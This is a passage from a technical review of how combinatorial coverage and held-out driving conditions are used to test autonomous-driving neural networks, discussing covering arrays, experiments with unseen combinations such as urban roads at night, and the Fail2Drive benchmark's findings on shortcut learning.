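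These figures are biased towards the claim, because a fault that needs nine conditions to coincide will rarely occur, and people can only report the faults they meet. The pattern is still plausible for ordinary code, where a programmer writes each decision as a test of a few conditions. If a program fails whenever A, B and C are all true, one test with all three true will reveal the fault, whatever the other settings are.

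A neural network has no such written decisions, and it tends to fail on only some of the inputs that share a combination. In the digits experiment, a missing pair lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% at the smallest rotation, so the network still got most of the images with a missing pair right. If a car misses one pedestrian in five in some 3-way combination, a covering array that includes the combination once will miss the problem four times out of five. Cody and colleagues also warn that testing a unique combination once may not be enough.

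None of the driving or image studies described here shows that six is an upper limit for neural networks. Klück and colleagues call the strength that driving functions require "an open question". *Analysing experimental results* (Klück, Wotawa and colleagues, 2021) had already examined how many parameters it took to produce crashes in two emergency braking systems. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a testing method for deep learning, treats the idea that most failures come from small combinations as an assumption of combinatorial testing. NIST's four-factor account of the 2016 Tesla crash does not help, since the truck's direction alone may explain that failure. Camposampiero and colleagues found that smaller missing combinations tend to be harder, which is a reason to start with pairs but does not set an upper limit.

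To settle the question for a particular car, someone could collect its failures in simulation, change one condition at a time in each, repeat every variant enough times to measure a failure rate, and count how many conditions each failure needed. Klück and colleagues list a similar analysis as future work.

Even for conventional systems, real test sets fall well short of 6-way coverage. A set of 7,489 spacecraft tests, not designed as a covering array, contained 94% of the pairs of settings but only 54% of the 5-way combinations, according to NIST. A set of tests for an aircraft system contained every pair and triple, and 70% of the 5-way combinations.

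### Choosing the factors and their values

A coverage figure is only as reliable as the list of factors it is based on. Engineers usually write this list, drawing on the ODD or on published test protocols, as Klück and colleagues did. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) derives the list from a model of the domain, then uses it to build test sets and to decide which images to collect next. If the list leaves out something that matters, such as what a pedestrian is carrying, a data set can reach 100% coverage without containing any examples of it. In the digits experiment, coverage was no longer linked to error when Cody and colleagues removed the factor based on the images' appearance and kept only the simpler ones.

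Lanus, Lee and Freeman tested which factors matter in RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. They included or excluded training images according to five recorded properties, then used a regression to test whether coverage of each property affected a detector's performance. On a score that combines missed aircraft with false alarms, the effect was statistically clear for landscape type, hour of day and image resolution, and borderline for season. They found no effect for camera angle. A developer could use the same approach to shorten a list of driving factors, although it requires a separate round of training for each thing left out.

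How the list divides conditions into factors also changes what full coverage guarantees, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out in work on models that answer questions about images. If weather is a single factor with the values light rain, heavy rain, light snow and heavy snow, covering all pairs requires a scene with a pedestrian in heavy snow. If the tester splits weather into type and intensity, covering all pairs requires a pedestrian in snow and a pedestrian in heavy weather, but these can be in different scenes. A test set can then score 100% without showing a pedestrian in heavy snow.

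The placement of boundaries between bins also changes the count. If the night scene in the worked example's training set had street lighting and the two probes did not, splitting "night" into lit and unlit would raise the measure from 7/11 to 9/11, because the probes would then contain a value, unlit night, that the training set lacks.

Testers must also choose a speed or distance to represent each bin. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, note that a speed that represents driving on a straight road may be wrong for a sharp bend. They made 50 defective versions of an adaptive cruise control and counted how many each test suite caught. One suite of 80 scenes covered all pairs using three expert-chosen values for each continuous quantity. Another suite of 80 scenes covered the same pairs but drew a random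 value from within the bin each time, and it caught significantly more defective versions. Random draws from the whole range, without bins, caught about as many with 30 scenes as the expert-chosen values did with 80. The faults were in a conventional controller, so the result applies to choosing test values, not to gaps in a neural network's training.

Testers need rules to exclude impossible combinations. If a scene has only one pedestrian, a second pedestrian can't have a speed, and two cars can't occupy the same spot. Without these rules, coverage could never reach 100%, and the tests would include scenes that nobody can stage. Klück and colleagues generated such rules automatically from their list of factors. But a rule can also exclude something that is possible and merely ought not to happen. A tester who marks "pedestrian on a motorway" as impossible can reach 100% coverage without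 ever testing it. Uber's design similarly made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes k-projection coverage, where k corresponds to t, to keep the numbers manageable while allowing for rules about impossible combinations. Its example has 20 conditions with three values each, which gives about 3.5 billion complete scenes but only 1,710 pairs. The rules shrink the list further but make the calculation harder, because the program has to check whether each combination can occur in some permitted scene.

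Cheng and colleagues also give each value a weight, and multiply the weights to find how many examples a combination needs. If night and pedestrian each have a weight of 3, the data set must contain nine examples of pedestrians at night. A single clip earns one ninth of the credit for that pair, whereas ordinary coverage would give it full credit. This partly addresses the problem of frequency, but experts have to choose the weights, and the method does not show that nine examples are enough. Their prototype proposes missing scenes for a camera system that detects the car ahead, and then creates the images synthetically.

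Full coverage with k = 2 would still not require a pedestrian on an urban road at night. That takes k = 3, and for 20 conditions with three values each it raises the list from 1,710 combinations to 30,780. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260, but 1,140 groups of three conditions with 27 combinations each come to 30,780.)

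## Changing one, two and three driving conditions at once

Counting the combinations missing from a training set shows where a system might fail, but not how badly. To measure that, researchers withhold some combinations from training and compare the system's results on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The most controlled experiments use pictures of single objects, because the researchers control everything in view. Simulated driving is less controlled, but it has a more important result for testers, which is that two changes together can do far less harm than either one alone, or far more than the sum of their separate effects.

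### Withheld pairings in pictures

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Madan, Henry and colleagues trained image networks to name both the object in a picture and the angle it was seen from. One of their data sets had 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of angle, which makes 25 pairings. They set aside five pairings for testing, with each model and each angle appearing in one of them. The training pictures might show a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and the test pictures a Thunderbird from the side. Every test picture therefore showed a model and an angle that had both appeared in training, but never together.

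The researchers then varied how many of the other pairings they used for training, while keeping the number of pictures the same. With more pairings, accuracy on the withheld ones improved substantially. Accuracy on familiar pairings fell somewhat, because each car model appeared in more pairings, which made the task harder. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test score would have concluded that the added variety was harmful.

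Two separate networks, one for the car model and one for the angle, did much better on withheld pairings than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. The shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar pairings, so accuracy on those was again a poor guide to accuracy on withheld ones. Madan and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised units, which respond to one car model from any angle or to one angle whatever the car. Their measure of specialisation rose along with accuracy on withheld pairings, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. The pattern held for five network designs and six data sets, including photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable.

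*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated variety from quantity more sharply. The pictures had two labelled properties, such as a digit and its colour. When each property had three values and the networks were trained on six of the nine combinations, they were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy at reading digits fell by about 78% on the other three. The drop was much smaller for some properties, such as 3% for an object's orientation in one data set.

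Even with four times as many training pictures, accuracy fell by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. In that experiment, though, each value, such as red, appeared in only one combination. If every 3 in the training set is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can answer by colour alone, and adding more red 3s will not correct it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about driving data, where night usually occurs with several kinds of road and road user.

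Adding combinations helped much more. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest reached 60% to 80%, and with wider coverage it passed 90% on most of the data sets. These figures are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations.

The networks that coped best had an additive internal code. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and in these networks the list for a combination was close to the sum of one list for each value. For driving conditions, that would mean:

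urban night ≈ urban day + rural night − rural day

A system with such a code could work out urban night from three conditions it had trained on. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is exactly additive and the lists for the different values are independent, a classifier needs only two combinations per value to get every unseen combination right. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that generalising to unseen combinations requires a code of this kind, with the directions for different properties at right angles, so that a change of light, for example, does not affect how the system reads the road type.

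Large pretrained networks have this structure only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINO, which learned from images alone. Both did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, but were reliable only after the classifier on top of them had trained on a wide variety of combinations.

### A new town and new weather

Driving tests of this kind date back to *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on the CARLA simulator. The researchers trained three driving systems in one simulated town and tested them there and in a second town. The training weathers were clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime just after rain. The new weathers were cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. Combining the two towns with the two sets of weather gives four test conditions: both familiar, only the town new,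 only the weather new, and both new.

The second town is an unseen value because it has its own layout, buildings and textures. Soft rain at sunset is close to an unseen combination, because the training included rain by day and sunset without rain. New weather did much less harm than the new town. One system, a conventional design with separate modules for perception, planning and control, reached its destination on 80% of journeys through an empty town in familiar conditions, 94% in new weather and 24% in the new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the training covered four kinds of weather but only one town, which fits what the picture experiments showed about variety. They also say that this system's perception happened to work better in the test weathers.

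Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used the same two towns for a harder benchmark called NoCrash, with test weathers that came even closer to being pure recombinations of the training conditions. The test weathers were sunset just after rain and soft rain at sunset, while the training weathers included noon just after rain, heavy rain at noon and a clear sunset. NoCrash also fails a journey if the car has a significant collision, whereas the 2017 test counted any journey that reached its destination in time as a success, even if the car had collided with something.

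*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) shows that success rates in the new town, by the 2017 measure, rose from about 40% for the original imitation-learning system, which copied recorded driving, to 99–100% for the best system of 2019. In dense traffic on NoCrash, the best network that Codevilla and colleagues tested completed 42% of its journeys in familiar conditions and 24% when both the town and the weather were new.

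On empty roads, the same network completed 97% of journeys in familiar conditions, 96% in new weather and 66% in the new town, but 90% in the new town with new weather. Codevilla and colleagues remark that one would expect two changes together to be hardest, and that earlier work had found the same discrepancy. A likely reason is that the weathers are not matched. "Familiar weather" is an average over four kinds, mostly at noon, while both new kinds are at sunset, and the network may perform better at sunset in that town.

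The amount of training also changed the result. Codevilla and colleagues had trained this network on ten hours of driving. When they trained the same design on 100 hours, it completed 72% of journeys in the new town but only 55% when the weather was also new, because 42% of those journeys ran out of time. They attribute this partly to the training data, in which a stationary car nearly always stays stationary for the next moment, so a network can learn not to pull away after stopping. They also trained the same design twelve times with different random seeds. They estimate that the seed can change the success rate in dense traffic by 38%, even when training starts from a pretrained network. A tester who measures a combined condition on only one trained network may therefore be measuring the effect of its random seed.

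### Five factors in one simulator

Town and weather are only two of the conditions that vary on a road. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used five factors:

- scene (rural or urban)
- season (spring, summer, autumn or winter)
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
- time (day or night)
- other road users (cars or animals)

These factors allow 96 complete combinations, although some, such as snow in summer, rarely occur. Mallak and Maalouf described each test condition by how many factors, from zero to three, differed from the training data.

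The closed-loop tests used VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds the camera view from recordings of real drives, so that the view shifts when the car steers differently from the original driver. Each driving network takes a camera image and returns a steering angle and a throttle setting. For the main comparison, all the networks trained on a single condition, a rural road on a dry summer day with cars.

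The simplest designs were a fully connected network, which links every input to every unit, and a convolutional network, which scans the image for local patterns. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. Mallak and Maalouf trained all three from scratch. They also trained small transformers on top of DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, leaving those pretrained networks unchanged. BLIP-2, like CLIP, was pretrained on images and text. They gave some networks the last 16 frames instead of a single frame.

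| Driving network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, from scratch | 40.88% | 40.66% | 39.20% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer, from scratch | 63.28% | 56.28% | 49.43% | 17 ms |
| Transformer, from scratch, 16 frames | 60.51% | 46.32% | 36.91% | 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO | 86.20% | 81.86% | 85.33% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP | 86.89% | 84.77% | 89.18% | about 67 ms |
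| Transformer on BLIP-2 | 88.96% | 87.55% | 89.82% | 2,355 ms |

The single-frame transformer trained from scratch succeeded every time in its training condition. Its success rate fell by 37 percentage points with the first change and by about seven more with each of the next two. The 16-frame transformer succeeded only 61% of the time in its training condition, so its success rate had less room to fall. This qualifies Mallak and Maalouf's description of the 16-frame networks as more resilient to the first change.

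Pretraining made the largest difference. All three pretrained networks kept success above 80% however many conditions changed, though for them "unseen" means only unseen in the driving data. These results look more encouraging than those of Uselis and colleagues, but keeping a car on the road may require much less detail than naming every property of a picture.

Mallak and Maalouf also report how much success fell on average for particular changes.

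| Change from the training condition | Mean drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.15% |
| Day to night | 31.00% |
| Summer to spring | 15.23% |
| Cars to animals | 10.27% |
| Dry to rain | 6.86% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.63% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.02% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.62% |

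### Why the drops do not add up

The measured drop on an urban road at night is 28.63%, which is smaller than the drop for either change alone (31.15% and 31.00%). If the drops were additive, the combined drop would be about 62%.

One reason the combined drop can be smaller than the sum of the separate drops is that a run can fail only once. If a car would miss the same sharp bend either in a town or in the dark, that failure is counted in both single-change tests but only once when the changes are combined. The combined drop would be about 31% if the two changes caused failures in exactly the same runs, and about 52% if they caused failures independently.

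But overlap cannot explain a combined drop below 31%. Either darkness made some urban scenes easier, or the tests differed in another way. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore edges that the network relies on. Alternatively, the daytime urban routes may have been harder, because VISTA replays real drives and the day and night recordings may come from different streets. Mallak and Maalouf used the same routes for every network, which allows a fair comparison between networks but not between conditions.

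Changing two conditions together can also reduce performance by more than the sum of the drops from changing each alone. For example, a car might be able to follow either the painted lines or the edge of the road. It can drive on an unlined road by day, when it sees the edge, and on a lined road at night, when it sees only the lines. On an unlined road at night, it has nothing to follow. Testing each change alone shows no drop, but the car fails every time the two are combined. Perfect results on single changes therefore don't limit how large the combined drop can be.

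The 81.02% drop for spring to summer combined with day to night may be an example, but part of it may be due to the network tested rather than to the combination. Only a network trained in spring can be tested on a change from spring to summer, and the one that Mallak and Maalouf describe is a transformer trained from scratch on five recorded drives. On average, it did worse than similar networks trained in summer or winter. The 31.00% drop for night alone comes from a different mix of networks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

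Comparing all four conditions for the same network is safer. The last column of the next table shows what the success rate would be if the two drops simply added up.

| Network and task | Familiar | New place | New weather or light | Both new | If drops added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, modular system, straight ahead | 98% | 92% | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Same system, whole journeys | 80% | 24% | 94% | 47% | 38% |
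| Codevilla and colleagues, 10 hours of training, empty roads | 97% | 66% | 96% | 90% | 65% |
| Same design, 100 hours of training | 96% | 72% | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Mallak and Maalouf, BLIP-2, rural to urban and day to night | 100% | 60.6% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

The top row is the most alarming for a tester because the combined result could not be foreseen from either change alone. Driving straight ahead on an empty road, the modular system lost only six points in the new town and did slightly better in new weather, but its success rate halved when both changed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that its perception failed systematically in complex weather in an unfamiliar town. The planner needs perception to find a drivable path, so when perception fails, the whole system fails. On whole journeys, the same system did better with both changes than adding their separate effects would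 predict, so the direction of the error depends on the task.

Mallak and Maalouf trained two transformers of the same kind from scratch, each on five drives, one on dry summer days and the other on snowy winter days. With one condition changed from training, the winter network succeeded 98% of the time and the summer network 65%. With two conditions changed, the figures were 49% and 50%. The test conditions differed between the networks because the changes were relative to each one's own training data. Still, someone choosing between them from single-factor tests would have expected the winter network to have a large advantage, which it did not have when two conditions changed.

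The number of changes is also a poor guide to difficulty because each average covers only a few conditions: five with one change, seven with two and three with three. On average, BLIP-2 does slightly better with three changes than with one, and Mallak and Maalouf take this rebound as evidence that the changes interact. But a dry summer day in town with cars (60.6%) and the same day with animals (63.6%) are by far the worst of the 15 conditions. They lower the averages for one and two changes respectively, while none of the three-change conditions is a dry day in town. Without those two conditions, the rebound disappears and average success falls with each added change, from 96.1% to 91.6% to 89.8%. The interaction between town and night remains, because it does not depend on the averages.

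Testing darkness and pedestrians separately can suggest which factors deserve attention, but it does not measure the success rate when both are present. A tester who cares about pedestrians at night therefore has to test the two together.

### New values or new combinations?

A network trained on one complete condition has been exposed to only one value of each factor, so every factor changed in a test takes a value that was absent from training. For the networks in the main comparison, no test combines familiar values in a new way. The 31% drop for night therefore reflects a first exposure to darkness rather than familiar darkness in a new setting.

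Mallak and Maalouf came closer to testing recombination when they widened the training data for the BLIP-2 network. They trained one version on rural roads by day and by night, and another on those two conditions plus urban roads by day. All the training data came from dry summer conditions with cars. The second version had therefore trained on urban roads and on night driving, but not on urban roads at night.

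| Test condition | Trained on rural day | Plus rural night | Plus rural night and urban day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | In the training data |
| Urban night, cars | 84.8% | 89.2% | Not reported |
| Rural night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Urban day, animals | 63.6% | Not reported | 87.5% |
| Urban night, animals | 86.0% | Not reported | 86.8% |

Only the missing figure for urban night with cars would test pure recombination. Getting it should require no new training, since Mallak and Maalouf already had the trained network and had run the other two versions in that condition.

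The nearest available result is for urban night driving with animals, which did not appear in training. The broadest training gave 86.8%, compared with 86.0% after training on rural day alone. With 100 test runs per condition, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The network may still have combined what it had learned. Its 86.8% lies between its results for rural night with animals (85.7%) and urban day with animals (87.5%), where only the animals were new. Not having trained on urban and night together therefore seems not to have lowered its result. But the network trained only on rural day did about as well, so the test was too easy to show whether training on towns and darkness separately helps with towns in darkness. A better test would start from a combination on which the narrowly trained network does badly, then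 add each condition in it to the training data in other combinations.

Wider training helped most clearly when it added the driving condition that had been missing. Success on urban days with animals rose from 63.6% to 87.5% once the training included urban days with cars. Oddly, adding rural nights to the training also raised success on urban days with cars, from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though this added no urban driving.

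Mallak and Maalouf also report that training on 14 recorded drives instead of five raised mean success in changed conditions by 11.8 points. However, the five drives were from spring and the 14 were from summer. With summer drives only, the mean rose from 52.4% with five drives to 57.2% with 14, a gain of 4.8 points. A network trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, more than the network trained on five spring drives. The content of the drives seems to have mattered about as much as their number, which is consistent with the picture experiments.

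### Under seven seconds of driving

Each run lasted at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 93 metres. A network can succeed by staying on the road past a few parked or moving cars, and small steering errors have little time to build up. Success over such a short distance is weak evidence that a car could complete a whole journey. If a car has an 89.8% chance of getting through each stretch and the stretches are independent, its chance of getting through ten in a row is about 34%.

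The runs also contain no pedestrians. Mallak and Maalouf found that replacing cars with animals made a fairly small difference, and they note that this change affects the car's own steering and throttle less than a change of light or scene does. A car can keep to its lane without recognising what is beside the road, so the result does not show that the car would respond safely to a person stepping off the kerb at night.

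The best-performing network, BLIP-2, was far too slow to drive a real car. It took about 2.4 seconds per decision, while the simulation needed one every 33 milliseconds. The simulator can pause for each decision, so a 6.7-second run would take about eight minutes to compute. A real car at 50 km/h would travel about 33 metres between decisions, and the network would make only two or three in the entire test.

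This objection applies much less to the other pretrained networks. The one built on CLIP took about 67 milliseconds and had a mean success rate of 86.4% across the changed conditions, compared with 88.5% for BLIP-2. DINO took about 40 milliseconds and reached 84.0%. Neither keeps up with 30 frames per second on the researchers' hardware, but a car could run either at a lower frame rate. They might not drive as well that way, because the car would travel further between corrections.

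## The Fail2Drive benchmark: matched familiar and unfamiliar routes

Mallak and Maalouf's day and night recordings may have come from different streets, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop in success. Fail2Drive, a benchmark Gerstenecker and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this problem by testing a driving system twice in the same place. It has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The familiar route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scene or nothing unusual. The changed route keeps the same road, starting point and traffic but alters one thing, for example by replacing a crossing pedestrian with a deer. The altered scenes fall into 17 classes.

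The routes average 219 metres. A route that short usually contains one scene, so a failure is easy to trace. *Bench2Drive*, an earlier CARLA benchmark with the same scoring, points out that results on longer routes also depend more on chance.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving systems, each with three random seeds. Five use only cameras. TransFuser++ also uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator.

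| System | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned systems' success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. PlanT had the highest success rate of the seven on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones, so a developer choosing between the two by their familiar-route scores would have picked the one that did worse on changed routes.

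### Why the benchmark needs an expert driver

A failure on a changed route means little if no driver could have completed it, for example because an obstacle left no gap or an animal stepped out too late for any car to stop. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore extended an existing rule-based driving program to handle the new scenes and ran it on every route. Its 95.3% success rate shows that nearly all the changed routes are solvable.

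The expert receives exact object positions, however, so its success shows only that a driver who knows where everything is can find a safe path in time. The cameras may not supply enough information to do the same. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *RoG-DAgger*, where they used a similar expert to retrain SimLingo. They built a version of the expert that planned only around road users within SimLingo's field of view. Its success rate on Bench2Drive was 81.8%, compared with 92.3% for the original expert, and they attribute part of the difference to the restricted view. A person driving the changed routes from the camera images alone would be a useful second check.

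### Combining two scores into one

Each run gets a driving score and counts as a success or a failure. *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) defines the driving score as the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor for infractions, and success as completing the route with a perfect driving score. A car that reaches the end after scraping a parked van keeps part of its driving score but fails the route.

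Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

On familiar routes, SimLingo has a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3%, which give a combined score of 80.9. On changed routes, its driving score is 71.7 and its success rate is 55.0%, which give a combined score of 62.2, a relative fall of 23.1%.

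The harmonic mean is zero whenever either part is zero, so a combined score of 0 means that the car never completed a route cleanly. It may still have driven most of the way each time.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also took the four systems with combined scores above 70 on familiar routes and compared their results by what the changed route required.

| What the changed route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean change |
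|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering around an obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

Leaving out the weaker systems is reasonable because relative changes are unstable when the starting score is low. For example, UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rose by 84.2% on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13.

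### What the pairs isolate

The pairs best isolate the effect of unfamiliarity when both routes require the same action. If a car stops for a pedestrian but hits a deer at the same spot in the same traffic, road layout and timing cannot explain the difference. The pairs that test slowing and stopping all meet this condition, so the 7.2% fall is a fairly clean measure of that effect.

The 53.6% fall is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of unfamiliarity and added difficulty. Four classes test new behaviours: a fully blocked road, a wall across the road, pedestrians walking along the lane, and a pedestrian crossing while the car passes a construction site. In the first three, the familiar route has no hazard. In the fourth, it has the construction site but no pedestrian. A better match for the blocked road would be a familiar scene in which the car also has to stop and wait,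 such as a queue at a red light.

Difficulty seems to account for little of the fall, since the expert's own success rate dropped by less than two points across the benchmark. But its developers wrote it with these scenes in mind, so its results don't measure how hard the scenes are for a system that has to work out what to do.

Each pair also tests a single change, so the benchmark does not measure how changes interact, as the experiments with town and night did.

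### Familiar objects in new arrangements

The benchmark categorizes its 17 classes by what the car has to do. Sorting them by what is new about each class groups them differently.

| What is new | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The arrangement of familiar objects (10 classes) | Cars parked at odd angles; construction sites with parts missing; construction sites to the right of the road; construction sites in the opposite lane; a pedestrian crossing at a construction site; pedestrians walking in the lane; crowds on the pavement; an ordinary car taking the right of way; a car braking without brake lights; a fully blocked road |
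| An object or its appearance (5 classes) | Animals; walls across the road, most of them showing a photograph of a road; partly covered stop signs; printed pictures of a child or a red light; pedestrians stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object |
| Either, depending on the route (2 classes) | Custom obstacles in the lane; harmless objects on or near the road |

The boundaries are rough. Hay bales block some of the roads in place of trucks or vans, and some construction sites contain substitute objects.

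The scenario in which an ordinary car takes the right of way comes closest to a pure unseen combination. Ordinary cars are common in CARLA's standard scenes, but only emergency vehicles cross a junction when they should give way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, SimLingo and PlanT had noticeably more collisions. Both models had apparently learned to associate this behaviour only with emergency vehicles.

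New arrangements of familiar objects sometimes caused more trouble than new objects. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often responded correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, but were more likely to misclassify or ignore pigs and crocodiles. Familiar trucks and vans across the road lowered scores much more. PlanT's combined score dropped by 69.5% on the fully blocked roads even though it had the exact position of every object, so better detection would not have helped. It also would not have helped TransFuser++ in one case, when the system detected the vehicle in its path and still planned to drive at full speed.

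With pedestrians walking along the lane, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it hit someone in 87% of the runs. SimLingo also describes in writing what it is doing, and it often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. It had trained on following vehicles and slowed as if it were following one, but not enough.

All four systems failed the wall scenes, and their combined scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo steered along the road pictured on the wall and correctly described a vehicle in the picture. The photographs were probably not the only cause of the failures, because the car also had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear, and the same systems did badly at ordinary blocked roads. Comparing the plain brick wall with the photographic ones would separate the effect of the photographs from that of the blocked road, but only about one in five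 wall scenes used brick.

Some failures result from how CARLA scores driving. With partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises. A safety engineer would treat this very differently from driving through the junction without stopping.

### The construction site without its cones

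In CARLA's standard construction scene, an obstacle marked by a large warning sign and traffic cones blocks the lane, and the car should move into the next lane. A network can learn to change lanes when the lane is blocked, when it detects cones, or when it detects the sign. Since these occur together in training, all three rules give the right answer, and the one the network has learned cannot be identified from its training score or an ordinary test score. A rule that works only because of such a coincidence is called a shortcut.

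Gerstenecker and colleagues removed cues to separate their effects. When they removed the cones but left the large warning in the lane, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0. PlanT still had the position of the remaining obstacle, so it must have been relying on the cones to time its lane change. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.15 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.74 to 56.12.

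PlanT also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line and a construction site beside its lane, though neither blocked its path. The mailbox was small and stood roughly where a cone would. PlanT had failed to avoid a real obstacle when the cones were missing, and the two errors together are stronger evidence of a shortcut than either would be alone.

The evidence is weaker for TransFuser++, because TransFuser++ already did badly at the standard construction site. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that it had learned the pattern the site makes in the lidar data, since SimLingo, which has no lidar, did better. The two systems differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to retrain TransFuser++ without lidar and remove the sign again. Each class also has only about six pairs, because 100 pairs are divided among 17 classes. The construction class is divided further by which part is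 missing, so a fall from 100 to 0 may rest on only a few runs.

The results with custom obstacles suggest that the problem extends beyond construction sites. A driver can avoid a solid object in the lane without first recognising it, yet with large, clearly visible objects in the lane, the combined scores were only between 11 and 12 for HiP-AD, PlanT and SimLingo, and 22.78 for TransFuser++.

Adding such a rule helps. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a program that checks a driving network's planned paths against detected obstacles and rejects unsafe ones. If it rejects them all, a general-purpose model that processes images and text chooses another manoeuvre. When the simulator supplied the exact surroundings, a network with this program succeeded on 90.3% of routes, averaged over the familiar and changed halves. PlanT, which also gets exact positions, averaged 71.5%. The comparison is imperfect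 because the underlying networks differ, but it fits the idea that PlanT had enough information about where things were and lacked a general rule about blocked space.

Newer driving networks still succeed less often on changed routes than on familiar ones when they drive alone. *AutoAgent0* reports success rates of 93.3% on familiar routes and 70.7% on changed ones for TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, and 95.0% and 75.0% for BridgeDrive. The relative falls, 24% and 21%, are close to the average for the original seven networks, even though both newer networks do better on every kind of route.

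### Whether anything is unseen after training on the web

Fail2Drive allows pretraining on general web data, so a network may have processed thousands of pictures of deer before the test, but it is unlikely to have been trained to brake for one.

Treating recognition and response separately therefore helps. Web pretraining may teach a network to recognise a deer even if its driving data never shows a car braking for one. Fail2Drive can still detect that gap because it scores the driving. However, a high score cannot show whether the network worked out the response from its driving experience or had already learned it from web text about deer on roads. This distinction matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether networks can recombine what they learn, though it may not matter to someone buying the car.

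SimLingo is built on a pretrained vision-language model, but its performance still fell more on unfamiliar routes than that of any other system that uses cameras. Its written descriptions do not reliably improve its driving either. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without the text. Generating the text improved driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

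More relevant driving experience did help. Zhong and colleagues found that SimLingo's original training data contained few near-collisions, although SimLingo often got into them when driving. They let it drive on CARLA's public training routes, recorded how their expert handled the dangerous moments, and retrained it on those recordings. Success on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 55% to 66%, but barely moved on familiar routes, from 79.3% to 80.0%. The retrained system often stopped at fully blocked roads, a scene absent from the training routes. Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's vision-language model, which could account for some of the gain, though they report that the two versions performed similarly in early tests.

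Fail2Drive's routes, pictures and explanations are all on the web, so networks pretrained after April 2026 may have trained on them. There is no evidence that this has affected any result, but nobody outside the developer can rule it out for a network whose training data is undisclosed.

### How a held-out test wears out

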